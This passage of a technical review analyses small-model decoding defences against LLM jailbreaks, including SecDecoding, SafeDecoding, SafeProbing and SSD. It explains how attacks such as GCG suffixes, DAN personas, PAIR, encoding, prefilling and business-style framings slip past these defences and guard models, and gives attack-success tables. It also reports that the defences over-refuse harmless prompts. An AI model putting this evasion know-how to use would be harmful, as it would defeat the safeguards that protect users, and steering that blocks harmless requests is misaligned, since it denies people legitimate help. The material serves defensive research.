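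Fine-tuning on refusals should rarely produce an expert that complies with requests its base model refuses, but the formula doesn't rule this out. A harmful request phrased like a search query might resemble the 18 harmless examples more than the 36 harmful ones, and fine-tuning could have made the expert more willing to answer it.

The divergence therefore measures how far fine-tuning changed the prediction for a particular prompt. It tracks recognition only if the small base model complies with harmful requests and the safety-tuned expert refuses the ones it recognises. Wang and colleagues focus mainly on the expert when they state their limitation, but the defence also needs a base model that does not refuse.

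### Models that register harm and comply anyway

There is more research on the gap between recognising harm and expressing it in the output probabilities, mostly in models several times larger than SecDecoding's small expert. Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, in Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that follow it, just before the answer begins.

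At each of these positions they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. Then they checked which average the exceptions resembled. At the end of the request, harmful prompts that the model went on to accept mostly still looked like other harmful prompts. By the end of the formatting tokens, they looked like accepted ones. The score for harmfulness averages this comparison over all $L$ layers:

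$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^l,\mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $h^l$ is the hidden state at the end of the request in layer $l$, the two $\mu$ are the averages, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means that the model internally groups the request with the harmful ones.

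This resemblance could be accidental, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the models' hidden states. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This separates the judgement of harm from the tendency to refuse. When they shifted the hidden states of a harmless request towards the harmful average, Qwen2 began to answer "Certainly". Shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No". The other two models behaved similarly.

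Their results also show how often recognition survives. They used the sign of the score to classify prompts that had already got past each model. These are the shares that the model's own hidden states still marked as harmful:

| Model | GCG suffixes | Jailbreak templates | Persuasion | Plain requests accepted anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
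| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

GCG suffixes evidently suppress refusal but leave the model's recognition of harm nearly intact. Persuasive rewording often changes how the model classifies the request. Qwen2 is the least reassuring case, because its hidden states for nearly half of the successful template attacks, and for nearly half of the plain harmful requests it accepted, fell on the harmless side of the cut-off. The cut-off was set at zero for convenience, and a better one might catch more of these requests. Still, many of these failures look like failures to recognise harm, and a small model from the same family is unlikely to recognise it better.

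*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar variety in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN, a prompt that gives the model a persona without rules, suppressed the internal signal for refusal but not the one for harm. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code to complete, suppressed both. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied, so these signals alone do not determine whether the model complies. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR, and moderately for CodeAttack.

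### Asking the model in the middle of its answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, built a defence on this late recognition. They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a disclaimer. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses at random points in the answer, appends the words "Note that this is", and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". If $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are the tokens of that continuation, the score is

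$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P\big(w_i \mid \text{prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is"}, w_{<i}\big)$$

A low score means the model assigns the disclaimer a high probability. SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal when the score is below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. In one example, a guide to identity theft, the score was 4.37 after the bland introduction, 0.16 after the first harmful details, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting oneself.

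Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this with seven jailbreak methods, each applied to 520 harmful requests, and used the guard model Llama Guard 3 as the judge. A version with some extra training reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 69% to 5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 2% for Mistral-7B. Without that training, which is the more relevant case here, the models still recognised most of the attacks. On three of the methods, the untrained version reduced the average ASR from 82% to 10% for Qwen2.5 and from 89% to 13% for Mistral. It wrongly stopped 23 of XSTest's harmless prompts with Qwen2.5 and 17 with Mistral.

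The extra training used about 1,000 examples and cut the ASR on those three methods to 7% and 2%, with fewer false alarms. So even this set, nearly twenty times the size of SecDecoding's, mainly sharpened a distinction the models already made. It may have improved only how they expressed it, since it taught them when to write the disclaimer.

Some attacks also defeated the recognition. DRA has the model reconstruct a disguised request before answering it. On a different set of harmful requests, only 48% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to DRA were safe with untrained SafeProbing, and 50% of Qwen3-8B's.

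Timing also made a large difference. Checking only after the answer was complete left the ASR of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds its own library of strategies, at 71% for Qwen2.5, barely below the 73% without a defence. Checking during the answer reduced it to 4%. So the recognition does appear in next-token probabilities, but only after a phrase that prompts it and close to the harmful text. SecDecoding adds no such phrase. It compares the small models' predictions for the next token of the answer, where the probability of a fluent continuation can outweigh the same recognition. It also steers most strongly at the first token, before the answer contains any harmful text.

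### SafeDecoding's failure on the same attacks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also reran SafeDecoding. No ready-made full-size experts existed for their two models, so they trained new ones with the official scripts and default settings. The average ASR over the seven methods fell from 69% to 67% for Qwen2.5 and from 88% to 81% for Mistral. But Qwen2.5 became more vulnerable to IFSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and the ASR for that method rose from 6% to 33%.

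The size of the experts cannot explain this. Each was a tuned copy of a model that gives a high probability to "illegal and unethical" when asked partway through an answer, yet it did not steer the opening tokens towards refusal strongly enough to change the outcome. This suggests that the experts recognised the harm without showing it in their output probabilities. It does not prove it, because SafeProbing detects harm in an answer that is already under way, while SafeDecoding's expert has to detect it in the prompt, where it is best disguised.

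The new experts may also have been poorly trained. With SafeDecoding, Mistral still gave harmful answers to 37% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak, compared with 56% with no defence. A better-trained expert might have blocked more of the jailbreaks too.

### How much a rise in refusal words proves

SecDecoding relies on weak signs of recognised harm in the small model's output probabilities. The main evidence for this approach is that the probability of refusal tokens rises even where fine-tuning fails to prevent a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues averaged this rise over the first five tokens.

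However, their chart doesn't include this measurement for harmless prompts. Training on refusals could raise the probability of "I'm sorry" for all prompts, in which case the rise would be weak evidence of recognition. The average can also rise while the probability falls for some prompts, which matters because SecDecoding has to deal with each attack separately.

A model can also open with refusal words and then comply. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that replied "I cannot fulfill your request" and then complied, because the prompt had told it to discard its earlier rules. In such cases, an early refusal token is weak evidence of recognition, and pushing the target towards one may achieve little.

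There is less evidence from models close in size to SecDecoding's small expert. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters using a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. The probe separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet nearly every harmful request succeeded once Kwon made the answer begin with "Sure, here is". This shows that small models can register undisguised harm and still comply. It cannot show that they recognise disguised harm, because the forced opening comes after the prompt and, as Kwon points out, does not change how the model reads the prompt.

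The same probe was much less confident about harmful requests worded differently from those in its training data. Small models also make the opposite error of refusing harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of those in XSTest, although the probe gave them a low average score for harm. A small expert can therefore refuse a prompt without recognising anything harmful in it.

### When the small models cannot read the request

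Encoded requests are a hard test of this distinction because the target model may be able to decode them when the small models cannot. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compared models from one developer and found that more capable models could read ciphers that weaker ones could not. In an exploratory test, Kwon found that encodings a model could not decode, such as Base64, also removed its internal signal of harm, while role-play did not.

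Guard models have the same difficulty. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked any of 100 harmful prompts written in Base64. The guards could have failed to read the prompts, or they could have read them but not blocked them. To distinguish these explanations, the study prompted the model underlying each guard to write out the decoded text, but this check gave usable results for only a few of the encodings. A similar check on SecDecoding's small models would help explain their failures.

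A small model that cannot read a request still predicts a next token, and the divergence depends on that prediction. The model may make up a different request and comply with that. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports that models often claimed to have decoded a Base64 prompt and then carried out an unrelated harmless task. For example, Mistral 7B answered a request about breaking into Wi-Fi networks with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. If both small models start to comply in this way, $d$ stays near zero and the target, which has understood the request, answers it unhindered.

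The effect of confusion is harder to predict. If both small models would say that they do not understand, their predictions again cancel out. But fine-tuning may have changed how the expert expresses confusion, for example from "What do you mean?" to "I'm sorry, I don't understand". Several of those words are on SecDecoding's list of safety tokens, so $d$ would rise and the signal would steer the target towards an apology. That might well stop the harmful answer, even though neither small model had recognised any harm.

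Such cases would also distort the measured ASR, because a confused reply containing "sorry" would count as a refusal under Wang and colleagues' list of refusal phrases.

The expert might instead refuse any prompt it cannot understand. Poor comprehension and frequent refusal can go together. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), a code-writing model of 350 million parameters refused 55% of malicious requests and one of 3 billion refused 50%, while small models that did respond often gave irrelevant output. If SecDecoding's expert refused a prompt it could not understand and its base model did not, the steering would push strongly in the right direction, so the "only if" in the third premise is too strict.

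A model that reacts to the form of a jailbreak prompt may also block harmless requests in that form. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Llama Guard 3, which blocked 94% of harmful requests whether they were plain or wrapped in code. Four other guards were much worse at spotting the wrapped ones. But Llama Guard 3 also blocked 61% of harmless requests in the code wrapper, compared with 10% without it, so it was partly reacting to the wrapper. SecDecoding's 18 harmless examples are ordinary search queries, so the expert can't learn from them to treat harmless encoded prompts differently from harmful ones.

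The small models have a second chance to recognise harm, because they also process the target's answer. If the target starts by writing out the decoded request, or answers in plain English, the small expert can recognise the harmful content there, much as the larger models could in the SafeProbing experiments. By then, however, the signal has begun to fade, and the expert would have to interrupt an answer already under way, whereas all 36 of its training refusals come at the beginning.

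## When the divergence is weak, contradictory or indiscriminate

A small expert can recognise an attack, refuse it, and still steer the target model badly. In stating SecDecoding's limitation, Wang and colleagues warn that the divergence between the small models may be "too weak or inconsistent" to make the target safer. Experiments on other defences point to another fault, which is that the steering can push harmless requests towards refusal as hard as harmful ones. In the two-token case, where $\delta$ is the expert's extra preference for refusing and $m$ is the target's margin for complying, the three faults are as follows:

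- The signal is too weak if it favours refusal but $\alpha\delta$ stays below $m$.
- It is contradictory if it favours refusal at one token and compliance at the next, or if the small expert and the target refuse in different words, so that raising one refusal lowers the other.
- It is indiscriminate if $\delta$ is about as large on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.

SecDecoding can err in more than one of these ways. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested it in *SafeSpec*. With SecDecoding, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was no safer than without a defence, and Qwen3-32B scored 42% for over-refusal on XSTest.

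### The same signal on two targets

Whether a signal is too weak depends as much on the target model as on the small models. The target's margin between refusing and complying can be read from its first-token logits. *GradShield* (2026) uses a similar measure, the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". As fine-tuning made several models less safe, this score began to drop when the attack success rate (ASR) began to rise.

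SecDecoding's results for DAN, the persona without rules, allow an indirect comparison between targets of different sizes. The same small pair guided both Qwen2 targets, on the same public prompts and in the same chat format, so the safety signal at the first token was identical. DAN still succeeded in 28% of cases against the 7-billion-parameter target and 40% against the 72-billion-parameter target. With the Llama pair, the figures were 33% for the smaller target and 44% for the larger.

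On at least 12% of the prompts, the smaller target refused and the larger one complied when the Qwen2 pair steered them. Size may not be the reason, because other developers had fine-tuned the larger, 72-billion-parameter model to remove its safety training, which probably widened its margin in favour of complying. But both Llama targets had lost their refusals in a similar way, and the larger one was still harder to protect.

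A signal can also end too soon. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a safety-trained model of 3 billion parameters to guide five models of 7 to 8 billion. Fine-tuning for medicine, finance or mathematics had made three of these models less safe. The method mixes the small model's probabilities into the opening of the answer, generates three versions, and returns the one that a judge model rates safest. It normally guides the first six tokens. With that setting, the mathematics model began a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues guided its first 20 tokens instead.

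The results also differed sharply between plain and disguised requests. On AdvBench, which uses plain requests, the five models' average refusal rate rose from 38% to 92%. On WildJailbreak, which uses longer, disguised attacks, it rose by only 1.5 points, to 21%. It is unclear from these rates whether the small model missed the disguised attacks or recognised them but steered too weakly. The finance model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak fell by 9.5 points, although the same small model had made it refuse far more often on AdvBench.

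### Refusals in different words

Contradictory signals are most likely when the small models and the target come from different families. Wang and colleagues tested this by using a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models to guide the Qwen2 targets. The two families split text into different tokens, so the method translates the small models' predictions by turning each Llama token back into text, splitting that text with Qwen2's tokenizer, and sharing the token's probability among the resulting pieces.

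No probability is lost when a word is one token in both vocabularies, but when Qwen2 splits it in two, some goes to the second piece, which makes no sense as the next token. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they divide the probability or turn the result back into the logits their formula needs. Chawla and colleagues translate only the small model's 50 most probable tokens and, by default, discard any without a single-token equivalent. Between model families, this affected about 12% of those tokens.

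Despite the crude translation, the Llama pair protected both targets well. These are the ASRs with each pair, together with simple averages:

| Attack | 7B target, Qwen2 pair | 7B target, Llama pair | 72B target, Qwen2 pair | 72B target, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| PAIR | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
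| SAP30 (a published set of attack prompts) | 1% | 9.2% | 3% | 14.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 0% | 2% | 16% | 4% |
| Translation | 4% | 6.2% | 6% | 11.3% |
| Average | 0.7% | 3.1% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The Llama pair did worse on SAP30 and on translated requests, but for the larger target it did much better on DeepInception and ReNeLLM, and better on average. A pair from another family can therefore steer the target better against some attacks. One possible reason is that the Llama base model, if it was the one used in the main experiments, no longer refused requests, so the expert could diverge from it more.

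Wang and colleagues also report near-zero ASRs for GPT-3.5 when the small Qwen2 models guided it through an interface that showed only its five most probable tokens. This result is hard to rely on because four of the five rows of figures, including those with no defence and with SecDecoding, are identical to the Qwen2-7B rows on every attack, which suggests a copying error.

The paper describes one way steering across families can go wrong. If the small models and the target prefer different refusals, the signal can lower the probability of both refusals and leave a harmful option more likely than either. This is reportedly uncommon, but the paper gives no count.

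An invented example shows how such a mismatch can turn a refusal into compliance. Suppose that the target tends to refuse with "I can't", while the fine-tuned small expert has learned to begin with "Sorry". For simplicity, "I" here always opens a refusal, and all three tokens count towards the divergence. The target's scores are relative to "Sure":

| First token | Small base model | Small expert | Target's score before | Target's score after |
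|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.7 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.25 | −11 | −1.3 |

The expert is more likely to refuse than its base model, with a total refusal probability of 0.55 instead of 0.50. But it has moved probability from "I" to "Sorry", and a signal strength of 9.5 causes the same shift in the target. "Sorry" gains almost ten points but remains less likely than "Sure" because its initial probability was so low. "I" also falls below "Sure", so greedy decoding now picks "Sure". The target's probability of refusing falls from 73% to 43%.

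The conflict can also arise after the first token. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Gemma both began most refusals with "I", but Llama-2 often continued with "cannot" and Gemma with "am unable". Small models trained on one of these phrases would favour the same first token as a target that uses the other phrase, but would steer it away from its usual second token.

### Steering that also affects harmless requests

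Suppose safety fine-tuning had raised the small expert's preference for "Sorry" by the same amount on every prompt. The steered target would then refuse every request where its original preference for complying over refusing was smaller than that amount. This could still reduce the ASR, because a safety-trained target may comply with an attack less confidently than it answers an ordinary question. But only the target would be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so a fall in ASR is not enough to show that the small expert recognised the attacks. Among harmless requests, those that sound harmful would probably be refused most often, since the target is already close to refusing them.

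Adjusting the strength of an indiscriminate signal does not make it more selective. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined steering that changes a model's internal activations instead of its logits. As the strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose along similarly shaped curves. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that SafeDecoding promotes refusal on every query, and that no such fixed strategy can curb over-refusal while keeping the model safe.

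*ALIGNBEAM* reports that guidance from a small model doubled Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 11% to 22%. The rate stayed near 20% whatever weight the small model received, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to the small model's own tendency to refuse too much. On XSTest, the rate rose from 5.6% to 40%. That figure may overstate how often the model refused harmless prompts, because the paper lists 450 XSTest prompts, which suggests that the 200 unsafe ones were included.

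Indiscriminate steering can also spoil answers without causing refusals. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) steered a safety-trained model of 7 billion parameters by subtracting the logits of an uncensored version of it at every token. At full strength, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

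This is an extreme case. At full strength, the subtraction removes everything the two models have in common, including much of what makes their text fluent, whereas SecDecoding adds the difference between its small models to the target's complete logits. Applying the subtraction only to passages that a guard model had flagged reduced harmful answers further, to 4.6%, and overall quality stayed at 49.6. Much of the loss of quality therefore came from intervening where there was no need.

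SecDecoding's variable strength should limit such damage, and with the Qwen2 pair it mostly does. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common falsehoods, Qwen2-7B scored 57.5 without the defence and 56.8 with it. But with the Llama pair, the score fell from 51.9 to 43.2 for the 8-billion-parameter target and from 66.2 to 54.4 for the 70-billion-parameter target.

Extra refusals cannot explain these drops. Wang and colleagues took the answer letter with the highest probability at the first token, so the steering must have changed the ranking of the letters. The signal evidently contained differences between the small models that were unrelated to refusing. A base model stripped of its refusals may give a stronger signal under attack but also add more noise on harmless questions. The effect depends on the questions, since the same targets lost only 0.7 and 1.5 points on MMLU,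 a broad test of knowledge.

### Why one strength cannot suit every request

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), a defence by Wang, Zhu and Cheng, puts a single small expert directly into SafeDecoding's formula. It has no small base model to subtract, so the result includes the whole difference in ability between the expert and the target.

The expert was TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Wang, Zhu and Cheng fine-tuned it with a method from Qi and colleagues that teaches a model to break off a harmful answer it has already begun. The targets were Vicuna-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama2.

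They first tried a fixed strength on the 13-billion-parameter target. They measured safety with a prefilling attack, which supplies the first tokens of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue, and usefulness with GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A low strength gave too little protection, and a high one badly damaged the target's performance on GSM8K.

The reason is easy to see in an invented case. For strengths below 1, SafeDecoding's formula is a weighted average of the target's and the expert's probabilities, $(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,p'$:

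| Next token | Target | Small expert | Score at $\alpha = 0.3$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, under attack | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Compliance, under attack | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Correct digit in a sum | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Wrong digit in the same sum | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

In this example, the combined model refuses the attack only at strengths above 0.55 and produces the correct digit only below 0.45, so no single strength works for both. At 0.3 it gets the sum right but complies with the attack, and at 0.8 it does the reverse. In arithmetic, one wrong digit early on can also ruin every later step.

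SecDecoding's published tests would not easily reveal this kind of damage. MMLU and TruthfulQA require only one token per question, so errors cannot build up over a long calculation.

### How SSD decides when to intervene

SSD avoids a fixed strength by switching between a permissive mode and a protective one. To choose between them, it measures how often the small expert and the steered model agree. In its role as draft model, the expert proposes three tokens at a time. For each token of the answer, SSD records whether the expert's proposal was accepted. It then computes the match ratio for each block of seven tokens:

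$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{n=7(i-1)+1}^{7i} I(n)$$

Here $I(n)$ is 1 if the $n$-th token came from the expert and 0 otherwise. On a harmless request, both models should give helpful answers, so their words should often match. Under attack, the target complies while the expert tries to refuse, so the ratio should drop. On average, it was clearly lower for prefilling attacks than for GSM8K, especially at the start of the answer. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) accordingly distinguishes SSD from ordinary speculative decoding because SSD uses the draft model to change safety on purpose.

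SSD begins every answer in the permissive mode, where it considers only tokens that both models rank highly and gives the expert a strength of 0.3 for the Llama2 targets. If none of the target's top few choices is among those tokens, SSD ignores the expert and considers the target's own ten highest-ranked tokens. This lets the target give answers that the small model could not have written.

A match ratio of 0.6 or less, meaning that fewer than five of the seven tokens matched, triggers the protective mode. SSD then considers the ten best tokens of each model, whether or not the other model ranks them highly. Taking the union instead of the intersection matters because an attack can push every refusal token far down the target's ranking. The strength rises to 0.8 for Llama2. (The published pseudocode prints the switching condition the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

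Nearly all of the protection depends on this switch. With two possible tokens and a strength of 0.3, an expert that gives refusal a probability of 1 can make it the more likely choice only if the target already gives it a probability above 0.29. In the protective mode, the expert can do this even when the target gives refusal a probability of 0, provided that the expert's own refusal probability exceeds about 0.63. Wang, Zhu and Cheng raised the protective strength to 2 for Vicuna, which is easier to attack, and this lowers the threshold for the expert to 0.25.

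SSD always generates the first seven tokens in the permissive mode, so it may let a compliant opening through at the point where SecDecoding would steer against it most strongly. It relies instead on the expert having been trained to break off harmful answers. But the agreement threshold for switching modes falls by 0.1 after each block in which the mode stays the same, because the two models tend to agree more as an answer grows. After 42 tokens in the permissive mode, the threshold reaches zero, and only a complete lack of agreement could still trigger a switch. If the harmful part of an answer begins later than that, SSD is unlikely to react.

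### Results against prefilled answers

Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested SSD with 330 harmful instructions and the opening tokens of harmful answers to them. Another language model, Qwen-max, judged the results. The table gives the ASR for openings of 20 tokens, and the GSM8K scores with and without SSD:

| Target | ASR, no defence | ASR, SSD | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.24% | 5.76% | 15.9 | 13.7 |
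| Llama2-13B | 32.42% | 5.45% | 32.3 | 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.79% | 10.30% | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.84% | 5.85% | 81.8 | 75.2 |

For Llama3.1 the expert was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. SafeDecoding made almost no difference to this attack, leaving ASRs of 34.55% for Llama2-7B and 68.79% for Vicuna. Fine-tuning Vicuna itself with the method used for TinyLlama left an ASR of 26.67%, so the small expert protected it better than direct training did. These are strong results for an expert with about a sixth of Vicuna's parameters. But the harmful requests were in plain language, so the tests show that a small expert can turn recognition into effective steering but provide little evidence of whether it would recognise a disguised request.

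The difference in ability still hurt performance. Llama2-13B, the largest target, lost 5.8 points on GSM8K, almost a fifth of its score. It lost only 0.8 points with SafeDecoding, whose expert was as large as the target, though SafeDecoding steers only the first few tokens, so it has less chance to interfere with a calculation. Direct fine-tuning did far more damage to Llama3.1-8B, cutting its score from 81.8 to 10.3. On general instructions, SSD lowered the ratings of the Llama2 and Vicuna targets by less than 4%.

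SSD also caused little over-refusal. Llama2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of XSTest's safe prompts without a defence and 20.8% with SSD, as judged by a language model. Counting refusal phrases instead gave 26.8% and 30.4%. For SafeDecoding, the rate was 28.4% using the judge and 65.6% using the phrase count, so over a third of its answers contained a refusal phrase but were not judged to be refusals.

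### The weaker results on Vicuna

SSD did less well when the attack disguised the request. Against Vicuna, each attack used 50 harmful requests:

| Attack on Vicuna | No defence | SSD | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| GCG | 86% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 58% | 8% | 0% |

The Llama2 targets are less informative here, because most of these attacks failed against them even without a defence. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest that SSD fell behind on Vicuna because TinyLlama and Vicuna have very different conversational styles, but they did not test this.

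A difference in style should make the two models agree less often, even on harmless requests, so SSD should switch to its protective mode more readily. If style is the cause, the problem probably arises within that mode, where the expert's refusals might fit badly with what Vicuna has already written, as in the example with "I" and "Sorry".

But the difference in style was also present in the prefilling test, where SSD cut Vicuna's ASR by more than 58 points, and with plain harmful requests, where the ASR was below 1%. PAIR, GCG and DeepInception differed in the form of the request. Poor recognition by the small expert would explain this pattern at least as well as the difference in style. SafeDecoding's better results fit this explanation too, since its expert was a 7-billion-parameter copy of Vicuna, but they could also be due to its steering from the first token.

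The match ratios of the failed cases could help decide between these explanations. A high ratio would mean that TinyLlama had complied with the attack, or that SSD had masked its tendency to refuse. A low ratio would mean that SSD had detected the disagreement but steered badly. Wang, Zhu and Cheng published only average ratios, for GSM8K and the prefilling attacks.

### When the small expert is deceived as well

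SSD, like SecDecoding, treats agreement between models as a sign that the request is safe, so it cannot detect an attack that also works on its small expert. If TinyLlama also starts to comply, the two models propose similar words, the match ratio stays high, and SSD stays in its permissive mode.

In SSD, the match ratio compares the expert with the steered model, and the two can agree partly because the steered model already contains some of the expert's own probabilities. Giving the expert more weight in the permissive mode can therefore hide a disagreement. Wang, Zhu and Cheng offer this as the likely reason that the ASR of the prefilling attack rose to 8.18% when they raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 for Llama2-7B. (Their main results give 5.76% at 0.3, but this comparison lists 4.50%, which is the main results' figure for the fine-tuned target.) The same change reduced the ASR of GCG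 and PAIR to 2% each.

The two designs respond differently if the small model is confused rather than deceived. In SecDecoding, the outputs of two equally confused small models may cancel each other out. SSD compares its expert with a target that may have understood the request, so the expert's confusion lowers the match ratio and triggers the protective mode. This might stop a harmful answer by accident, but it would also happen on a harmless problem that is too hard for a model of 1.1 billion parameters. SSD cannot tell from the match ratio whether the expert is refusing or confused, and in the protective mode it gives the expert more influence over the answer.

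## How small models cope with attack forms they were not trained on

If the small expert fails to recognise a disguised attack, both SecDecoding and SSD treat it as an ordinary request. The fourth premise is that attackers can find disguises that work. Hardly anyone has tested this premise on an auxiliary pair, so most of the evidence comes from guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and from small chat models that researchers attacked directly.

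### What can be new about an attack

An attack can be unfamiliar to a model in several ways:

- **Wording.** The request avoids the usual warning words, or has a meaningless string attached to it.
- **Framing.** The request comes in a plausible setting, such as a job, a research project or a story.
- **Encoding.** The text is in another notation, or the letters are pictures made of characters.
- **Language.** The request is in a language that is rare in safety training.
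- **Conversation.** The attacker spreads the request over several turns, each of which looks harmless.

New framings, new encodings and multi-turn attacks demand different abilities from a small model. With a new framing, the model can read the text but has to infer what the answer would be used for. With a new encoding, it has to decode the text before it can judge the request. When an attack is spread over several turns, it has to combine the pieces.

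Safety training may fail to cover any of these attack forms because of the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023. The mismatch is extreme for SecDecoding's small expert. Its 36 harmful training prompts were apparently all plain requests, so nearly every disguise is new to its refusal training, including those that researchers have known for years. Some disguises may have appeared in the small base model's earlier training, but Wang and colleagues did not examine which. An attacker may therefore not need to invent a new disguise. Whether the expert refuses a disguised request depends on how far the refusals it learned on plain requests carry over.

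### Guard models on unpublished prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the most striking drop in performance. Young tested ten openly available guard models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The public prompts include ordinary questions, openly harmful requests and well-known jailbreaks. Most of the new prompts put a request in a business or research setting.

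Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and LlamaGuard-3-1B's fell from 60.9% to 51.0%.

These scores exaggerate the effect of novelty for some guards. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore do well on the first set and badly on the second, even if it finds new attacks no harder than old ones. Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which allows a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts it caught in each set:

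| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
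| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general. Even if a guard got all ten wrong, its last figure would rise by only about seven points.

LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent fall of 26 points shrinks to about three, because it catches few harmful prompts of either kind. The falls for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large. Granite-Guardian hardly falls, but it starts from a low level. It flagged about half of the harmful prompts, passed 12.5%, and gave no usable verdict on the remaining third or more. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot, sometimes producing the harmful content it should have blocked.

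Qwen3Guard's score may have fallen on the new prompts because its developers had trained it on some of the public ones, which would have inflated its score there. Young considers this plausible but cannot prove it. The new prompts may also be harder to judge for reasons other than their novelty. One of Young's examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", and a guard that lets this through has not obviously made a mistake. Young's annotators agreed closely on which prompts were harmful, but a guard can judge only from the text.

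The new set is also small, which gives the results a margin of error of about eight points, and it consists of attack styles that Young expected to succeed. The experiment therefore shows that good guards can fail badly on prompts written to get past them, but it cannot show how often real attackers will succeed.

The guards also struggled with familiar attacks. In total, 291 prompts got past at least seven of the ten guards. The new set is only about half that size, so at least half of the 291 must have been public prompts, and role-play jailbreaks such as DAN were common among them.

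### How quickly a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a detector loses accuracy as attacks change. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to tell the two apart using prompts from the first month, then tested it on the following months.

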